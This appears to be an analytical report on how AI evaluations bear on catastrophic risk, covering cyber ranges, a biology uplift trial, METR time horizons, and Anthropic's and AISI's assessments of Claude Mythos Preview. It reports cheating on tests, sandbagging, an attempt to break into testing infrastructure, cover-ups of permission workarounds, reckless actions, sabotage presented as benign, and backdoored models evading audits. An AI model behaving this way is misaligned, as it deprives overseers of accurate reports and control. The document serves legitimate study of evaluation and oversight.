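Their main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. In the original test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act on the results. With it, the model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on its first attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts. Treating the original 5 per cent as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of 20.

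A tester can also stop too early. Performance on The Last Ones was still rising when Mythos Preview reached its limit of 100 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, found that each tenfold increase in the computing power a model uses on the task adds about the same amount of progress. The paper found no level at which the gains stopped, so the score depends partly on how much computing power the tester allows.

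AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. AISI warned that this did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. Within weeks, a newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs, so the earlier failure was not the limit of what Mythos Preview could do.

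Failures are still evidence, and their weight depends on the detection rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are more informative than if every model had failed, because the two Astra models showed that the range could be solved with AISI's testing software. A different set-up might still have suited GPT-5.6 Sol better. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an earlier evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI may well mean different things by "hardened", so the two results need not conflict, but Zero Energy would have surprised a reader who took the earlier result as a general limit.

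How much the missing upper bound matters depends on the threat model. If the worry is that people will misuse a system, Barnett and Thiergart say, testers don't need to find everything it could do. They only need to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out its abilities. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training, and can probably outdo amateurs, though perhaps not a hostile state. If the worry is that a system will act on its own, being better than human attackers is no longer enough, because the system might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out.

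Testers lose most of their advantage when a developer publishes a model's parameters. Anyone can then remove the safeguards and keep improving the tools around the model for years, so a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous has to remain true whatever techniques people invent after its release. AISI found that GLM-5.2, whose parameters were published in June 2026, got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier.

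### Why a success may not be conclusive

Barnett and Thiergart's claim about successes needs a qualification, because a model can reach the goal of a test without using the ability it measures. The model might find the answer on the internet or extract it from the software that marks the test. In July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often this happens in its hacking puzzles. The study counted a run as cheating if the model tried to reach the goal by a shortcut that was outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

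All five models in the study broke the rules in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted rule-breaking |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each rate comes from 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI used another language model to search the records for violations, and it regards the rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed some. More capable models did not break the rules more often.

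These are rates of attempts, and most of the attempts may not have affected a score. AISI's staff also read the records of the runs behind its published results by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating remains in the figures. This is a good reason to accept the results on the ranges, but it also shows that somebody has to check how a model completed a task, not just whether it did.

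Asking a model whether it committed a violation is a poor substitute for checking what it did. The models did not consistently admit to their violations, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87 per cent of its violations.

Even a low rate of rule-breaking can distort a result badly if it is concentrated in the hardest tasks. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this problem when it estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours of skilled human work when METR counted rule-breaking runs as failures, but more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, which is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for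 several of the most informative long tasks, so it did not solve the problem either.

A violation can be evidence of a different capability from the one being tested. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure by writing a program and running it on an outside service on the open internet. AISI said that the attempt could have worked against a less secure system. The attempt didn't help solve the task, but it is better evidence than a high score of what a model may do when it can't reach a goal by the permitted route.

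### Sandbagging

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that recognises a test of its hacking ability and performs badly so that its developer puts weak security around it. Sandbagging is a more serious problem than poor elicitation, which better tools might fix, because a model that sandbags may keep failing however good the tools are.

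One proposed remedy is to train the model further on correct solutions to relevant tasks. If the model already has the skill and is only withholding it, a small amount of training should be enough to reveal it. If performance hardly improves, the tester has some reason to think that the model never had the skill.

The method needs correct solutions to train on. Human experts can supply these only for known types of software flaw, but a system more skilled than its testers might find a new type. Barnett and Thiergart write, "We can't train on examples we don't have." The method is therefore weakest for the superhuman abilities that matter most in arguments about losing control.

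A large rise in performance after such training can also be ambiguous, because the model may have been hiding the skill or may have learned it during the training. The difference hardly matters for judging whether the model could become dangerous in the hands of an attacker, but it matters a lot for judging whether the model deceives its testers.

### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

Much of the worry in biology is about what a model would enable a person to do, so testing for it requires human participants, whereas a cyber range can show what a model does by itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience tried to complete five tasks that together model the process of making a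 virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, which researchers use to carry genes into cells and which is not known to cause disease.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, though all of them had four hours of training in using language models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

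The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it was with the internet alone, or increased it to more than two and a half times that rate.

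Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish, far more than did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Someone who had thought such an effect as likely as no effect at all should therefore lower their probability only from 50 to about 40 per cent after the null result.

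The researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main endpoint by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves somewhat less trust than the endpoint they had registered in advance. The AI group also did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

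The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 makes it unlikely that these models multiplied the average novice's chances on a typical task by three or more. This counts against the strong claim that by mid-2025 AI had turned untrained people into competent virologists. But the interval is consistent with a doubling, no effect, or a slight hindrance. A doubling could matter a great deal because, if many people were attempting something dangerous, about twice as many would succeed, even though most would still fail.

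Elicitation was a problem here too. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have commented on photographs of their work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that standard benchmarks may overestimate how much AI helps untrained people, because experts write the questions in technical language. They also suggest that their own trial may underestimate what more skilled users could get out of the same models.

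OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks after the trial started, and participants could use it only for the last two weeks. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, developers had released newer models and specialised biology tools. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Results that show a capability stay informative for longer than null results. Once a model has completed The Last Ones, we know that AI can do this, and later models will usually be able to do it too. But the finding that mid-2025 models gave novices little help is only weak evidence about the models of late 2026, about 18 months later.

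### How far this is from a civilisational harm

The cyber results support the early links in the chain from a test to a catastrophe, because they show real performance and, after AISI's checks, real capability. AISI told the models to attack, so the completed attacks are not evidence that a model would choose to attack anyone. The study of rule-breaking bears on propensity, but taking a shortcut in a test is much milder misbehaviour than trying to disempower humanity.

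These tests provide almost no evidence for the later links. Taking over a company's network is a serious crime, but it does not harm civilisation as a whole. To do that by hacking, a system or its users would have to disable, in many countries, services that people need to survive, and keep them disabled while the owners tried to restore them. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has defenders who fight back or repair damage, so success there is no evidence that intervention or recovery would fail. The results are still a reason to take precautions, because these skills may be precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities that appear before more dangerous ones.

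In the biological case a human supplies the harmful intention, so the AI does not need to have one. The trial tested only part of what else a catastrophe would require. Hong and colleagues gave the participants a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. Even if every member of the AI group had succeeded, the trial would have shown only that novices with AI can carry out these separate tasks in a laboratory provided for them. It would not have shown that they could obtain or make a dangerous virus, that the virus would spread despite quarantine, vaccines and treatment, or that the survivors would be unable to rebuild.

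## Extrapolating from the length of tasks that AI completes

A test result describes one model at one time, and developers release new models every few months. To judge future systems, people extend the trend in past results. The best-known series of results comes from METR and tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent.

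### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR first hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which gives less weight to unusually slow workers than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

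An AI model then attempts each task six times, and an automatic check decides whether it succeeded. METR's staff look through suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the time horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, that probability is one half for any $b$.

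METR's first estimates of the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 289 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. For the curve to pass through both points, $(27/289)^b$ has to equal 0.25, so $b$ is about 0.58. Each doubling of a task's length then cuts the odds of success by a third. For a task of 16 hours, or 960 minutes, $(960/289)^b$ is about 2, so the model should complete about 33 per cent of such tasks, even though its 50 per cent horizon is under five hours. It should also fail a fifth of the tasks that take a person 27 minutes.

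A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. At that length, a model's chance of success is about even on average, but it varies widely from task to task. When METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human working time evidently captures only part of what makes a task hard for a machine.

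Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, called the use of human time to measure difficulty a flawed premise. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked how well this measure works by re-analysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems, but elsewhere the relation was close to what METR assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

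### A trend with two speeds

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, compares the length of tasks that several AI models could complete, measured by how long the tasks took a programmer. The length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

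The 2025 paper estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 and the faster rate by about 17.

The choice of tasks affects the results. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours when METR replaced its old task set with a new one. The measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks. In January METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five of them. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had few others that could show its limit. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours" and warned that any figure above 16 hours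 was unreliable.

The curve itself adds uncertainty, because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten it. In a post, METR (2026) found that other reasonable modelling assumptions would lower recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and could double their 80 per cent horizons.

How cheating is scored can matter more than any of this. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending only on how METR scored the runs that broke the rules. That gap is 4.6 doublings, equivalent to more than 13 months of progress at the faster rate or about two and a half years at the slower one.

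On 20 November 2026 METR published new results from a set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is closer to the faster of METR's January rates.

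### From 16 hours to a month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. The time needed to get there from 16 hours, with a doubling time of $D$ days, is

$$D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{167}{16}\right) \approx 3.4\,D.$$

This comes to about 300 days if $D$ is 89 and about 665 days if it is 196. Counting from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AI would reach a one-month horizon in early 2027 or early 2028.

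GPT-6 Astra offers a rough check, since OpenAI began releasing it about five months after Mythos Preview. By then, the horizon would have grown from 16 hours to about 51 at the faster rate, or about 27 at the slower rate. A 40-hour working week falls between the two, though METR used a different set of tasks and the 16-hour starting point was only a lower bound.

The calculation assumes that growth continues at a constant rate. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR did not try to fit a curve that levels off, because the results showed no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling, and past results alone can't show how long the growth will last.

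The calculation also assumes that a month-long task differs from a day-long one only in length. METR counts only coherent pieces of work, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. A real month-long project usually involves other people, changing goals and results that can't be scored automatically.

A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for many purposes. If the curve relating success rate to task length kept the slope it had for Claude Opus 4.5, a model with a one-month horizon would reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of up to about 16 hours, and 99 per cent only on tasks of about four minutes. The last figure is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need such reliability, but a system that has to avoid detection for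 weeks probably does.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the graph provides almost no information about whether AI will replace most workers or threaten humanity. METR's tasks seldom penalise mistakes or require a model to deal with other agents, and a computer can mark all of them. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges much of this, including that its tasks resemble the work of a new contractor who doesn't know the project and that models do worse on messier tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

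Figures from inside the AI companies suggest that AI can reliably complete only much shorter tasks there than METR's results imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. This suggests that the agents succeed half the time on tasks of two or three hours at most, less than a tenth of a working week. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured, because an insider may finish a task in a tenth of the time that METR's contractors need.

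Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than forecast. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's graph would predict. At lower success rates, though, the picture is different. In March OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could do at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. On this evidence, METR's graph greatly overstates how much real work AI can do, but it may not be far wrong about how fast that amount is growing.

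Work that needs judgement poses a further problem for extrapolation. In one task in the November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kelly Hong of the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models some of Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

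### How a longer horizon becomes a claim about danger

The ability to do a month of programming does not by itself make a system dangerous. Most arguments from the trend to civilisational risk rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She expects systems produced by such a loop to be able to overpower human civilisation very easily.

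METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) alarmed many people in November. After 11 weeks of access to the company, METR judged that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from the company's use of its own AI. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. However, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

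Even if METR is right, a doubled pace on easily measured tasks supports only the start of Cotra's argument. The argument also requires that the loop continue when the remaining work is the kind models still do badly, such as choosing what to study, and that a system turn its research skill into power over people who could resist it. Time horizons don't measure whether a system could gain such power or would be inclined to try.

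### Whether the warning comes first

Developers' safety policies also rely on the trend, since they assume that precursor capabilities will appear early enough to leave time to respond. Barnett and Thiergart split this into two assumptions, that precursors exist in a form testers can measure and that testers will find them before the dangerous capability arrives. The original versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks explicitly included a "safety buffer" of this kind.

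Suppose the horizon doubles twice between the appearance of the precursor and the arrival of a dangerous capability. The warning then lasts 178 days at METR's faster rate and 392 days at the slower one. Testing uses up some of this time. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it doesn't evaluate every important one. If AI research sped up enough to halve the doubling time, the warning would halve too.

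If the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is smaller than expected, the dangerous capability could arrive between two scheduled tests. A single improvement in training might also produce both at once. Better elicitation can have the same effect without new training, as the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's performance in Project Naptime suggests.

Testers may also be missing the most capable models. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The general acceleration appeared only when METR included the internal models. This matters most for loss of control, because a misaligned system could do harm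 during training or internal use, before any pre-release test.

The cyber ranges provide evidence on both sides. Claude Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones before Mythos Preview completed it, which is the sort of warning the policies depend on. But AISI was wrong about Zero Energy despite all its test results, which shows that testers can detect a precursor and still misjudge how soon the next capability will follow.

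### Forecasts that have come due

Extending METR's curve produces a forecast with a number and a date, which anyone can check without knowing how the models work. This answers the complaint that forecasts about AI are unfalsifiable, at least for forecasts of capability. The dates of several such forecasts have now passed.

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Extrapolating from that, a doubling time of seven months predicts a horizon of about 5 hours for the best model of February 2026, and the four-month doubling time that METR had suggested for 2024 predicts about 10 hours. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The faster forecast was close to this measurement, while the slower one was at the very bottom of METR's interval.

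*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author, predicted that the length of tasks AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially. In a forum discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one commenter read its graph as showing an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, which the commenter took as strong evidence against the scenario's model. The forecast was wrong, as the year ended with Claude Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes, but by Naam's figures Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. The scenario also had AI completing tasks that take months by November 2026, much longer than the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. Zvi, however, puts METR's finding on the speed-up of AI research several months ahead of the scenario.

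Forecasts about messier work were less accurate. Marcus quotes, and calls absurd, a prediction from the spring of 2025 that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. OpenAI's 23 per cent success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 suggests he was right. Cautious forecasters have been wrong too. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was close to 2.

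Over periods of less than a year, METR's trend has predicted results on METR's own kind of task fairly well. None of these forecasts was about harm, so their success or failure is very weak evidence on whether a longer horizon brings catastrophe closer. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, did forecast harm. Speaking for himself in November 2026, he said there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Six months without such a disaster would be weak evidence against his view, though a disaster would be strong evidence for it. If "reasonable" means 10 per cent, the odds that he is right, rather than someone who sees almost no risk, would fall by only a tenth after six months without one.

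## Anthropic's alignment risk report on Claude Mythos Preview

Time horizons measure capability, not propensity. Anthropic had to judge the propensities of Claude Mythos Preview because its staff were giving the model long tasks on Anthropic's own systems, sometimes with little supervision. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April and slightly revised three days later, put the risk from the model's misbehaviour at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The main evidence was that Anthropic had looked for dangerous intentions in several ways and found none. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the searches were to find such intentions if the model had them.

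### The danger in question

In assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, and so make serious harm from later, more powerful AI more likely. It gave priority to tampering that would raise that likelihood a great deal, for example by increasing the probability of a "transformative global catastrophe" by half or more, say from 2 per cent to at least 3 per cent. Anthropic did not ask whether Mythos Preview could destroy civilisation by itself, and it excluded honest mistakes by the model and deliberate misuse by people.

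The company examined six ways this could happen:

1. The model does safety research slightly badly on purpose, all the time.
2. It sabotages a few well-chosen pieces of safety research.
3. It leaves hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit.
4. It corrupts the training data of later models.
5. It copies its own parameters to an outside computer and runs there.
6. It sets up an unauthorised copy of itself on Anthropic's machines.

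None of these would be a catastrophe in itself. They are all intermediate steps between a test result and a civilisational outcome, and the report attributes the remaining steps to future systems that nobody can test yet.

To do harm in any of these ways, the model would have to try and succeed. Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview might be able to carry out all the necessary tasks if it had enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to retry. Anthropic therefore couldn't use the simplest safety argument, that the model was too weak. It had to argue instead that the model was unlikely to try, and that Anthropic's staff would probably notice if it did.

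### Why finding nothing counted as evidence

Part of the case came from experience with earlier models. People had used Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors heavily, and Anthropic believed that none of them could hide a consistent harmful goal for long. If one of them had such a goal, somebody should have seen warning signs. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way, so the new model probably had no such goal either. The company gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been on their predecessors.

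Anthropic also monitored the training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, so a badly designed task can reward cheating. Anthropic checked the tasks beforehand and used AI monitors to examine the attempts. In a test on realistic examples of cheating, a key part of this monitoring reliably caught about 90 per cent of them. It did much worse on examples that a model had repeatedly reworked to escape notice.

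To find tasks that might teach a model to seek power, Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview score almost every training task from 0 to 100. No task scored above 18, and staff checked all those above 5. The company was relying partly on the model it was assessing, although the model would have had to underrate dangerous tasks consistently to hide them.

In about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the software that assigns rewards access to the model's written reasoning. A model rewarded partly for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and Anthropic does not know how much effect the error had.

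The argument depends heavily on Mythos Preview being bad at concealment, so Anthropic also tested this. In the SHADE-Arena test, the model had to complete a secret task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never succeeded when they wrote out long reasoning, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time. In another test, no recent model could reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation. Anthropic called the results moderately strong evidence that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out complex tasks in secret.

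A model that was good at concealment might fail these tests of concealment on purpose. Anthropic replied that scores on the secret-task tests had risen plausibly from one generation of models to the next, and that Mythos Preview probably couldn't fake a believable score without revealing this in its reasoning. But Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on the password test, which Anthropic found surprising. In a test of research skill, it also had several suspiciously good answers and deliberately submitted a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. Anthropic was still moderately confident that sandbagging had not spoiled its tests of concealment.

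The last part of the case was a behavioural audit, in which investigators, many of them AI models, put Mythos Preview in situations that might tempt it to misbehave. They found no sign of a consistent harmful goal. This could be because the model had no dangerous propensity, because it hid one, or because the circumstances that would reveal one never came up. Anthropic thought hiding was unlikely because of the tests of concealment, and that its staff's use of the model would probably have produced the revealing circumstances. It therefore concluded, "with moderate confidence", that Mythos Preview had no unknown propensity that would increase the risk.

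The report doesn't put a number on "very low", so no later event could show how far off the estimate was. The comparison with earlier models is more informative. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, meaning its behaviour best matched its developers' intentions, but probably also the riskiest. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

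### What early testing missed

Before staff could use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing an early version for signs of misalignment. According to the *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the risk report, the company had not done this before. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February.

When staff used the model, they found problems that the review had missed. Early versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, such as working around restrictions, and in rare cases they seemed to cover up what they had done. Anthropic acknowledges that the most worrying behaviour in this early period appeared during real work in complex settings, not in its tests. It also admits that it did not know how risky the model was when it first let staff use it.

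Observing real use therefore worked, and it avoids the problem that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. But Anthropic got the evidence only after exposing its systems to the model. That delay may be acceptable when the damage is limited, as it was when Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. Evidence that comes this late would not help against irreversible harm.

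Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this kind of recklessness, and designed them to differ from its tests so that the model would not simply learn to pass the tests. All the severe incidents Anthropic knew of involved versions from before its most effective changes. The model still had the milder habit of ignoring instructions in order to get past an obstacle. Anthropic thought it possible, though unlikely, that an extreme case of this could do serious damage as a side effect, for example by leaving a permanent security weakness.

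### Evidence from inside the model

A model's written reasoning can't establish what the model intended. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning, and it cites studies in which models left out unflattering information. It claims only that Mythos Preview probably can't reason through a long series of steps without writing some of them down. A simple act of sabotage might need no written reasoning.

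Anthropic's researchers therefore also examined the model's internal activity. The system card describes analyses of overly aggressive actions and two cover-ups. In one cover-up the model hid a way around a permission limit, and in the other it hid its access to the correct answer to a task. The researchers studied internal features that they associated with "transgressive action". They also looked for unstated awareness of being tested or graded, which a monitor reading only the model's reasoning would miss.

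This evidence could help to distinguish a blunder from a deliberate violation. If a model deletes files without explaining why, its behaviour alone may not show whether anything in the model represented the deletion as breaking a rule. An active "transgressive action" feature would suggest that something did.

But researchers need behaviour to interpret such a feature. They learn what it represents by looking at the texts and actions in which it is active. It might be active both when a model is about to break a rule and when the model recognises a rule it should follow. To tell these apart, researchers can strengthen or weaken the feature and watch what the model does.

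Anthropic did something similar by suppressing features linked to recognising a test. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions, but its tendencies to deceive, seek power and preserve itself changed little. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model was not faking its good behaviour during tests. However, it had no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that was faking, and it had not used the method in its most realistic audits. For now, internal evidence can change how researchers interpret a model's behaviour, but they can't establish from it alone that the model is inclined to behave safely.

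### The UK institute's sabotage tests

AISI tested Mythos Preview independently before its release. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. In some of them, the research would threaten the model's own continued operation. AISI found no case in which Mythos Preview or any of the three other Claude models it tested spontaneously sabotaged the research.

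A second test started the models partway through a task in which another model had already begun the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Claude Opus 4.7. This is less direct evidence of a propensity to sabotage, because a model may simply be continuing an existing pattern. The result still matters in practice, because companies may let one model take over another's work.

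Some of the task histories included explicit reasoning about sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in these cases, it presented its work as benign 65 per cent of the time, even though its reasoning indicated otherwise. The rate for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5 to 8 per cent. AISI does not know what caused the difference. A monitor that read the reasoning could still catch this deception, but a user who saw only the finished work might miss it.

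The absence of spontaneous sabotage supports Anthropic's conclusion, but all four models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked. The difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 is also a reason not to assume that related models share a propensity.

### How much a clean result is worth

Anthropic gives no prior probability that Mythos Preview was dangerous and no overall detection rate for its audit, so any calculation has to be illustrative. Let $p$ be the prior probability that a model has a dangerous propensity and $d$ the detection rate. If there are no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains after a clean result:

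$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

With a prior of 10 per cent, the results are:

| Detection rate | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 70% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |

A clean audit provides strong evidence at the top of this table but hardly any at the bottom. The audit would need a detection rate of about 99 per cent to lower the probability from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

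Several checks can do better than one if they don't all fail for the same reason. Two independent checks that each catch half of all dangerous models would together catch three quarters, leaving a probability of 2.7 per cent. If both miss the same models, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 5.3 per cent. Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as often independent, but the audit, the monitoring and the argument from earlier models all rely to some extent on models being bad at concealment, so a mistake about that would weaken all three.

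### Planting faults to measure detection

Researchers estimate detection rates by giving a model a known fault and checking whether an audit finds it. Anthropic had run four major exercises of this kind by April 2026, and its audits succeeded in the first three. In the fourth, researchers trained a model to put flaws into code only under conditions that the audit didn't produce, and the audit missed the fault. Anthropic's separate monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, and its training monitors flagged the data used to create it.

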